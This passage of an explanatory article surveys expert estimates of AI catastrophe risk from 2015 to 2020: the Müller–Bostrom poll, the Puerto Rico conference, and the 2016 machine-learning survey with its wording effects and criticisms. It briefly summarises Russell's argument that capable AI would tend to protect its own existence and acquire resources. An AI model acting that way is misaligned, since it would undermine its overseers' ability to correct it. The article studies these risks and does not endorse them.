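# Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, 2015 to 2020

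## What had been estimated before 2015, and what the Puerto Rico conference changed

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are figures, mostly percentages, for the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will kill all humans or harm humanity in some other way from which it never recovers. There are no past cases from which to calculate them. People have made their estimates by filling in questionnaires, multiplying guesses about the steps leading to a disaster, entering forecasts on websites, and quite often just saying how likely it seems to them.

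Many of the early figures that people still quote come from the five years or so after January 2015, when AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety. The period ends in March 2020, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. A few estimates were already circulating before the Puerto Rico meeting. They ranged from zero to about a quarter, and a good part of that range came from differences in the questions asked.

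### One belief, three answers

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If people survived but permanently lost control of their affairs to machines, for example, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A person's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as their estimate for extinction, and it could be much higher.

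Questions also differ in what they take for granted. A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first, usually that someone builds AI of a stated ability. An unconditional estimate already allows for the chance that nobody ever builds it, or that it comes after the deadline. That deadline is the estimate's horizon: "by 2100", say, or "in the next 100 years". Some questions have no horizon at all. Lengthening the horizon can only raise the figure or leave it where it was. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys puts it, a 5% chance within a hundred years is presumably at least a 5% chance for all time. (AI Impacts is a research group that runs and collects surveys about the future of AI.)

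Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that someone will build human-level AI by 2100, and a 20% chance that, if someone does, an existential catastrophe will follow soon afterwards. She thinks that everybody dies in two out of five such catastrophes, and that in the rest some people survive but have no say over their future. Suppose she is then asked three questions.

- How likely is an existential catastrophe, supposing that someone builds human-level AI? She answers 20%.
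- How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100? She multiplies 0.25 by 0.20 and answers 5%.
- How likely is human extinction from AI by 2100? She takes two fifths of the 5% and answers 2%.

She has not changed her mind between the first question and the last. Someone who saw the three percentages without the questions would probably think they came from three people who disagreed by a factor of ten.

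A poll's summary figure also depends on whether it is the median, which is the middle answer, or the mean, which is the arithmetic average. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5%, but the 82% answer raises the mean to 20%. Answers about AI catastrophe tend to follow this pattern, with many low answers and a few very high ones, so a mean from one poll is not comparable to a median from another.

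A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Before 2015, far more polls covered timelines than risk, and the risk question usually came late in polls that covered both.

### The polls up to 2013

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Most of the questions were about dates and industrial uses, but one was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Michie reported the answers in words, without percentages. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

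The people who worried most about AI were also reluctant to give percentages. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small non-profit in San Francisco that worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Writing on its behalf in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said they did not see their job as predicting whether things would go well or poorly. They argued that if the outcome were fixed in advance, there would be no point in trying to change it.

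The 5% figure in later lists of estimates comes from an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the survey in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. Respondents gave their best guess at the chance of each of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. The medians for "superintelligent AI", meaning AI far beyond human ability, were 10%, 5% and 5%. The median for extinction from all causes together was 19%.

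AI and weapons based on molecular nanotechnology tied as the most likely causes of extinction, with medians of 5% each. The median was 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. AI was the only danger whose median was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. The others dropped, often steeply, as the median for all wars did from 30% to 4%. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI which killed a billion people would go on to cause extinction, though the two medians may not come from the same individuals.

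The 5% figure has several limitations. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people filled in the form. They left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, in which case the true medians were lower. They also warned of "unpacking" bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when it is split into named parts. The form had no question about the chance that superintelligent AI would exist by 2100, so nobody can convert the 5% into an estimate conditional on such AI existing.

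The question also left out catastrophes short of extinction, anything after 2100, and harm from AI that is not superintelligent. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested this as a possible reason why the 2008 figure is so much lower than some later ones. But the commenter doubted that it explained much, because their impression was that researchers on catastrophic risk around 2008 mostly had extinction by superintelligent AI in mind anyway.

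Two smaller efforts followed. At another Oxford conference, on machine intelligence, in January 2011, 35 people (about 41% of those present) divided their probability among five outcomes of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) plotted the answers but gave no percentages for them. The probability was concentrated at the two extremes, and many individuals gave a high probability to both, so the pattern did not come from a disagreement between optimists and pessimists. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", because the respondents were few and had chosen to attend such a conference.

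Alexander Kruel got very different answers in 2011 and 2012 when he interviewed 37 experts, about half of whom worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He asked for the probability of human extinction given "badly done AI", which meant an AGI able to modify itself and not provably safe. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reproduces an arbitrary selection of the replies. Most are very low, such as "less than 1%", 0.001 and "near zero", even though the question assumed careless builders. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." An exception was Michael Dyer, who was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them around.

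Kruel's condition should have pushed the answers well above the 5% estimate from 2008, but they were lower. The most likely explanation is that Kruel asked different people. The 2008 respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they already thought the subject was worth a few days of their time.

### Müller and Bostrom's 18% and 31%

The largest poll before 2015 lets one see this effect inside a single questionnaire. Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, sent the same short form to four groups between late 2012 and the spring of 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. (The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers reused the name, shortened to HLMI, for a much harder test: unaided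 machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.)

In the last of four main questions, they asked respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to say how positive or negative the overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The table gives the mean answers for the two bad outcomes.

| Group | Invited | Answered | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | "On balance bad" and "extremely bad" together |
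|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% | 35% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 24% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% | 19% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% | 21% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% | 31% |

Both headline figures come from the bottom row. The 31% is the looser measure of catastrophe because it includes 13 points for "on balance bad", which covers futures that are merely worse than they might have been. The same respondents gave 52% to the two good outcomes.

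The 18% depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom point out the gap between the two groups of conference participants, which they call "theoretical", and the Greek association and the most-cited authors, which they call "technical". The label "theoretical" fits the AGI group badly, since they also say that most of its members do technical work. A commitment to building general AI, or to thinking about its effects, probably better describes what set that group apart. Weighted by number of answers, the two conference groups together come to about 22%, and the other two to about 7%. The conference participants supplied 115 of the 170 answers, so the overall figure is close to theirs. If the Greek researchers had replied at the same rate as the AGI group, the total would have been a good deal lower.

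Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that reviewed the polls on timelines, thought that only the group of most-cited authors avoided their usual faults. In the other polls, most respondents were not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been selected by an objective criterion. If the same reasoning applies to the question about outcomes, this group's 8% is the most credible figure from the poll. But it is a mean of only 29 answers, so three answers of 70% could account for nearly all of it, with the other 26 close to zero. The paper reports medians for the questions about dates but only means for the question about outcomes, so it does not show the typical answer.

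More than two thirds of those invited did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, let Müller and Bostrom quote his refusal: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. Those three answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than respondents did, but they were too few to settle much. The comparison also covered only dates, so whether non-respondents were less worried remains unknown. Müller and Bostrom said that they had wanted to gauge perceptions, not to get "well-founded predictions".

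The 5% of 2008 and the 18% of 2013 are not directly comparable. The first is a median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100, and the second is a mean estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, with no time limit. The later question also asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist. This looks like the most important difference but may matter least. The median respondent in 2012–13 thought such machines 90% likely by 2075, and for someone with that view the assumption changes the answer only a little. The use of a mean rather than a median, and the large share of AGI enthusiasts among the later respondents, could account for much of the gap without anyone having become more worried.

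### Three days in San Juan

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* included the poll's results. It argued that a machine much more intelligent than humans could be very hard to control and might well be the last thing humanity makes. The book reached readers far outside philosophy, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and by the end of that year newspapers were carrying warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Many AI researchers found the coverage embarrassing.

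The Future of Life Institute, which a group around the physicist Max Tegmark had founded in 2014, invited both sides to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee drawn largely from the mainstream of the field. The committee included all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the conference.

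The caption to the group photograph names nearly eighty people. Attendees included AI researchers, economists, law professors, Google executives and staff from most of the small organisations then working on AI risk. Several of them went on to produce or shape the estimates of the next five years, including Toby Ord, Katja Grace and Owain Evans. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describe Grace as a researcher at MIRI, and Evans was then a doctoral student at MIT. Grace and Evans later worked together on the 2016 survey.

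In the conference programme, the organisers came close to asking for probabilities. On the Sunday morning, a panel discussed whether and when anyone would create human-level AI. A late-afternoon session covered the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI able to improve itself could quickly far surpass humans. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke, and the printed questions included what the likely outcomes would be and how to raise the probability of a good one. Participants may well have exchanged estimates, but any they gave stayed private. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without that person's permission. They called this "Chatham House Rules", although the usual Chatham House Rule is looser and lets people repeat what they heard without identifying the speaker.

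The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reports a poll on timelines taken at the conference. The AI researchers' median answer for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely was 2045, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. The page gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of respondents. The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) adds that most of the AI researchers there put the odds of human-level AI this century above 50%. The conference produced no published figure for the risk of catastrophe.

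The Puerto Rico conference produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. *Scientists sign open letter focusing on AI dangers benefits*, a news report from the following week, quotes the letter's central request, that researchers work "not only on making AI more capable" but also on making it benefit society. Hawking, Musk and leading figures from universities and industry signed. The letter gave no probability for any danger, which probably helped it attract signatures, because people could sign it whether they thought the risk was one in a thousand or one in three. When asked for its own position, the Future of Life Institute said nobody yet knew whether AI in the coming decades would be more like the internet, with large benefits and fairly small risks, or more like nuclear technology.

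After the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. The *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists a first round of about $7 million in grants later in 2015. The conference also made it easier for ordinary AI researchers to discuss catastrophic risk without looking foolish, and surveys of those researchers depend on their willingness to answer. It is hard to say how much of the later work would have happened anyway, since Grace was already studying AI forecasts before she attended and Ord had long belonged to the circle around Bostrom.

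### AI between 2015 and 2020

By the spring of 2015 the quarrel over *Superintelligence* had cooled somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015) wryly observed that sceptics and believers wanted almost the same thing: a couple of bright people working on the early parts of the problem, with no panic and no ban on research. People who agreed on what to do could still disagree widely about how large the danger was.

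AI advanced quickly by the standards of the time. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many specialists had not expected this for another decade. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and at first held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Neither system could do anything like a person's whole job, and the people who estimated the probability of catastrophe in these years were thinking about very different machines.

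They also thought those machines were a long way off. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects a dozen polls, and in the pre-2016 polls that asked for probabilities, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI always fell between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts suspected that these dates were too early, because many of the respondents were trying to build general AI and people who do so are likely to be optimistic about it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the 2016 survey, which went to a broader set of researchers, gave a later date, 2057, on the closest comparable question.

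How much these dates affect a risk estimate depends on its horizon and on whether it is conditional. For someone who expected human-level AI in the 2050s, there were still several decades before 2100 in which things could go wrong, so the wait would lower an unconditional estimate to 2100 fairly little. The same person's estimate to 2050 would have had to be much smaller. A conditional estimate, like Müller and Bostrom's, would not have depended directly on the date.

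## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Most respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy. In May 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues put nearly the same question to a more ordinary group, researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is one of the most quoted figures on the subject.

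*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The team contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 of them (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The respondents came from 43 countries, and 82% worked in universities.

Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, recalls that the invitation deliberately mentioned only "progress in the field" and a payment, so that people could not easily decide whether to reply based on their opinions about risk. The form took about twelve minutes. The team had far more questions than would fit, so each person received a random selection. Some questions therefore have several hundred answers and others only two or three dozen.

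### The outcome question

For the question about outcomes, on the third of the survey's seven pages, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines better and cheaper than people at every task, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of overall impact on humanity "in the long run". The medians come from the 2017 paper. The means come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which reprints the 2016 results for comparison.

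| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 27% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 14% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 80% because each is the middle answer for its own row, and the person who gave the middle answer in one row usually did not give it in the next.

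The 5% median means that the researcher in the middle of the range gave a one in twenty chance of disaster, so at least half gave 5% or more. People sometimes take it to mean that one researcher in twenty expects a disaster, a mistake that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) corrects. Only 3% of the 2016 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher. That group contributes between 1.5 and 3 points to the 9% mean, so without them the mean would still be about 6% to 8%. A fair number of researchers between the extremes must therefore have given answers like 10% or 20%.

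Grace reports that 355 people answered this question. The paper gives the number of respondents as 352, but as 406 in its comparison of respondents with non-respondents. The team probably treated incomplete forms differently in each count. The discrepancy is too small to matter for the median.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who disclosed that Grace was then his girlfriend, discussed the results on his blog Slate Star Codex and noted that they resembled the answers of the hundred most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll. He was comparing medians with means, but the means are also similar. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2016, compared with 8% for the most-cited authors and 18% for Müller and Bostrom's whole sample. This fits the suspicion that the 18% depended heavily on who replied.

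### From the 5% to an unconditional estimate

The 5% is a conditional estimate. A respondent who was sure that nobody would ever build HLMI still had to answer as though somebody had. The question also had no deadline, so a catastrophe in the year 2500 would count. And "extremely bad" is a vague category, with extinction as its only example. In the methodology FAQ that she wrote for AI Impacts in October 2025, Grace counts this among the real weaknesses of her surveys: some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their comments, and nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction. (The FAQ mostly discusses the 2023 repeat of the survey, which used almost the same questions.)

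To get an unconditional estimate, one has to bring in the chance that HLMI arrives. The respondents' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 45 years, which means by 2061. The simplest calculation is

0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

This figure is the chance that HLMI arrives by 2061 and eventually has an extremely bad effect on humanity. The chance of a catastrophe by 2061 would be lower, because some of the harm could come after that date. The calculation also depends on four assumptions, all open to doubt.

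- HLMI is equally dangerous whether it comes early or late. If an early arrival would leave less time to prepare, the 5% is too low for HLMI before 2061.
- Science carries on as usual. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the timing question told people to assume no "major negative disruption" to scientific activity. With a 10% chance of a war or pandemic that stopped AI research, the 2.5% would fall to about 2.3%.
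- One can multiply an average by a median. The 50% is an average of everybody's forecasts, and the 5% is the middle answer. With the mean of 9% in its place, the result is 4.5%.
- People's worries are unrelated to their timelines.

The last assumption can matter more than it seems to. Suppose half the respondents think HLMI 90% likely by 2061 and half think it 10% likely, for an average of 50%. Suppose also that half put the risk given HLMI at 9% and half at 1%, for an average of 5%. The same two averages can go with different unconditional estimates. If the respondents who think HLMI 90% likely are the ones who put the risk at 9%, their unconditional estimates are 8.1%, the others' are 0.1%, and the average is 4.1%. If they are the ones who put it at 1%, everyone's unconditional estimate is 0.9%.

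The 2.5% also excludes disasters caused by AI less capable than HLMI. It is best read as a rough estimate of a few percent. The wording of the timing question matters even more than any of these assumptions.

### Sudden leaps, King Midas and safety research

Some arguments for taking AI risk seriously depend on how quickly AI would improve. If machines went from human level to far beyond it within a year or two, people would have little time to notice and fix mistakes. Grace and colleagues asked three questions about such an "intelligence explosion", and between 213 and 232 researchers answered each.

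The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty years. The median probability of a dramatic rise in the rate of technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For the two-year estimates, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25% for machines vastly better than humans and from 5% to 50% for the rise in technological progress.

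In the third question, respondents judged the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will feed back into further progress, which could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Twenty-nine percent called the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Alexander was puzzled that respondents found the argument so much more plausible than the event it predicts, for which he used the 10% figure. The closer comparison is with the 20% for a tenfold speed-up within two years. The argument allows nearly five, which might explain part of the gap. Respondents may also have found the reasoning sound without expecting the speed-up to happen.

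The survey also contained a short version of an argument by Stuart Russell. He argues that the goals people give to a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He also argues that any sufficiently capable machine will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it to do its task. If a machine optimises a function of *n* variables, and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Russell likens this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

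Seventy percent of respondents thought this argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem: 31% called it moderately important, 34% called it very important and 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field. Another 19% called it unimportant, and 11% said it was not a real problem. Yet 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable, or much less valuable, than working on other problems in AI. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, saw "broad support" among researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. The figures show broad support for the premises, but much less for the conclusion if it is that people should already be working on the problem. The two answers are compatible, since someone who expects HLMI in the 2050s can believe that the problem is serious but can wait.

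Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, and 12% wanted less. (AI Impacts later re-tabulated the answers as 49% and 13%.) The survey's broad definition of safety research covered making algorithms easier to understand, formally verifying AI systems, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, as well as research on long-term existential risk. A person could want more of the first three without worrying about extinction. Conversely, Grace points out that someone who expects disaster might see no use in safety research because they think the situation is hopeless.

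### How much the wording mattered

The team asked about dates in several ways, to see whether the wording changed the answers. It changed them enormously.

Most respondents said when they expected HLMI. A smaller group instead estimated when machines would be able to take over particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and finally all occupations, which Grace and colleagues call "full automation of labor". The combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years for HLMI and after 122 years for full automation. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too.

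Seven years later the gap was still there. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know why, but they offer several possibilities. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without disruption. The other group had just thought through several concrete jobs, which may have made automation seem harder. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or have answered about when employers would actually adopt the machines, although they were told not to. Alexander joked that the experts contradicted each other and often themselves. It is unfair to say they contradicted themselves here, because the two questions went to different people. But when two random halves of a profession give answers 77 years apart depending on the wording, neither answer can reflect a settled view.

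The direction of the question also affected the answers. When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, people gave a median answer of 40 years. Others were asked for the chance that it would exist in 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, rather than the 50% that would have been consistent. In most of the other forecasts too, people were more sceptical when asked for a probability at a fixed date than when asked for a date. As nobody knows which form gives better predictions, Grace and colleagues averaged the two. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and took the mean of all the curves to get the 45 and 122 years.

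These differences carry straight through to any unconditional estimate of the risk. The table multiplies the same 5% by three different answers about timing.

| How the team asked about timing | Answer | Multiplied by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, both forms of the question combined | 50% within 45 years | 2.5% |
| HLMI, "how likely is it in 40 years?" (median) | 30% | 1.5% |
| Full automation of labour, "how likely is it in 50 years?" (median) | 3% | 0.15% |

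The figure in the bottom row is about a seventeenth of the one in the top row, even though it is for a period five years longer. It is also a slight misuse of the data, because the 5% was an answer about HLMI, but the two events are so similar that this hardly justifies the difference.

Forecasts also differed by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had taken it in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years to HLMI, compared with 74 years for those who had taken it in North America. Respondents seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. According to AI Impacts, more than half of those who answered a question comparing their views on when HLMI would come with the typical AI researcher's guessed that they differed "not much".

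The 2016 survey had only one version of the outcome question, so nobody could tell whether the 5% was as sensitive to wording as the answers to the timing questions. Later repeats of the survey included questions specifically about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answers were 5% or 10%. These answers varied much less than those to the timing questions.

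### Criticisms and replies

Nearly four out of five people invited did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than relaxed ones, the 5% estimate is too high. Grace and colleagues compared public information about their respondents and 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and judged the differences small, but they were not negligible. On average, respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years, against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700, against 4,500), and fewer of them were women (5%, against 10%). Neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, which is reassuring about the dates, but that check did not cover the outcome question.

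Grace's FAQ has a better argument for the 2023 survey. Of the people who answered at least one question that year, 95% reached the end, so very few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. The argument is weaker for 2016, when only three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the outcome question. In the worst case, everyone in the missing quarter would have answered 0%. The median for all who started would then be the answer a third of the way up from the bottom of the recorded answers, which cannot be above 5% and is probably below it. The worst case is unlikely, since people abandon online forms for many reasons, but one cannot rule out a modest effect on the 2016 median.

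A small group of AI safety enthusiasts could not have produced the result. In 2016 only 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them gave alarming answers, excluding them would move the median only to the 46th percentile of the full sample. The team could check more directly in 2023, when respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everybody else, 5%.

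Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathers researchers' objections to the 2023 repeat, several of which also apply to the original. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part because many of the questions were written from what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will exist. This is a fair criticism of how newspapers use the 5%, because they usually leave out that condition. The objection is weaker against the survey itself, since respondents who doubted that HLMI was coming could say so in the timing questions, and their conditional answers are still usable if readers keep the condition in mind.

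Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying any mechanism. The 2016 form described one, in Russell's argument, but on a later page than the outcome question, and it included no question about the probability of that kind of disaster. The 5% figure therefore covers any kind of disaster, and respondents may have had quite different ones in mind, such as machines pursuing the wrong goals or governments using AI weapons.

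Critics also questioned the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and regards AI as a major threat to humanity. The 2016 survey had support from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias. Spending it that way would make little sense if the aim were to rig the result. Funders' interests probably help explain why a survey on AI progress included questions about extinction, but not why researchers who had barely considered the matter answered 5%.

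Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the 2023 survey ignored the main conferences on AI ethics. The two she named did not exist in 2016. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply to such invitations, and the 2016 comparison with non-respondents suggests she was right.

Another complaint is that too few people answered. Hundreds of people answered the 2016 outcome question, so the complaint does not apply to it. It does apply to the forecasts for individual milestones, some of which are based on answers from fewer than thirty people, split between two forms of the question.

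A harder objection to answer is that respondents who wrote "5%" may not have meant one in twenty. People who rarely work with small probabilities might write 5% for anything they consider unlikely, including things they would put at one in ten thousand if they thought about it. Grace raised this possibility herself in 2017, writing that the figure could "easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". Karger and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for it. In their study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were shown examples of rare events first, such as the chance of death by lightning.

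In her FAQ, Grace replies that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny chances too. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and would be expected to have corrected such a mistake, give similar or slightly higher figures. These replies make it unlikely that the typical respondent meant one in a million, but they do not show that the typical respondent could tell 5% from 2%. All five medians in 2016 were multiples of five, which suggests that people were choosing among a few round numbers, of which 5% is the smallest above zero. The layout, with five boxes to fill, may also have encouraged people to put a little in each, but the later questions, which asked for a single probability, produced medians no lower than 5%.

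AI researchers may not be especially good at foreseeing the effects of AI. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to justify their answers. Grace and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose forecasts were worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They thought AI might be easier to forecast, because progress in many technologies has been quite regular over long periods and an average of many guesses usually beats a single one. Both points help with forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but human extinction has no past trend to extrapolate, and averaging does not correct an error that all respondents share.

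Grace argues more modestly in the FAQ that, whether or not 5% is a good estimate, the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That seems right, and it is the safest use of the 2016 result. As a measurement of the risk, the result depends on the judgment of people whose forecasts nobody had yet been able to check.

### The milestone forecasts, ten years later

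The respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and some of these predictions can now be checked. Each person made predictions for four milestones chosen at random. A milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that these predictions would eventually provide evidence about the experts' reliability.

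The table shows three of these milestones. The third column gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%. The fourth gives the median answer from respondents asked how likely the milestone was within ten years (by 2026).

| Milestone | Answers | Even chance by | Chance by 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 24 | 2022 | 70% | Largely achieved in 2019 |
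| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 30 | about 2022 | 55% | Not achieved by 2022 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 2050 | 5% | Achieved in 2025 |

The StarCraft forecast was good. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professional players and reached the top league of the strategy game. It did not quite meet the milestone's exact terms, because it received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen, and its results did not show that it could beat the very best players half the time. The laundry forecast was too early. In late 2023 respondents to the repeat survey were still predicting when robots would manage the task.

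The respondents' forecast for the Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, was about 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant had scored 90.

Respondents to later surveys expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that this was already true of similar experts in 2019. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of routinely proving new theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2059. In October 2023, respondents to Grace's repeat of the survey put this 22 years away, in about 2045.

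The event happening is not enough to refute a 5% forecast, since one in twenty such events should happen. The 5% for the Putnam also comes from only about half of the 45 people who considered that milestone. Still, 25 years is a large miss. The respondents were not too cautious about every task, since their laundry forecast was too early.

The respondents' errors about the speed of AI progress have limited consequences for their 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That estimate concerns what happens after HLMI, which does not yet exist, so no event has tested it. An error about speed is also not evidence of whether they overestimated or underestimated the danger. People who failed to imagine how capable AI would soon become may also have failed to imagine how dangerous it could be, but they may equally have underrated how useful it would be in preventing harm. The record does cast doubt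 on the 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, which turned the 5% into an unconditional 2.5%. Someone who now puts that chance at 90% and keeps the respondents' 5% gets 4.5%, without being any more pessimistic about what HLMI would do.

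## Other polls of specialists and of the public

In March 2016, two months before Grace and colleagues sent out their questionnaire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni organised a much shorter poll. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was unhappy with the press coverage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he used the results to argue that experts saw no threat to humanity. Over the next few years other researchers polled AI specialists and the American public. Only one of these polls produced a probability of catastrophe, with a median of 2%.

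### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

The AAAI, the field's main scientific society in the United States, sent the poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with a long record of important work in AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it consisted of one question. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied:

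- in the next 10 years: nobody
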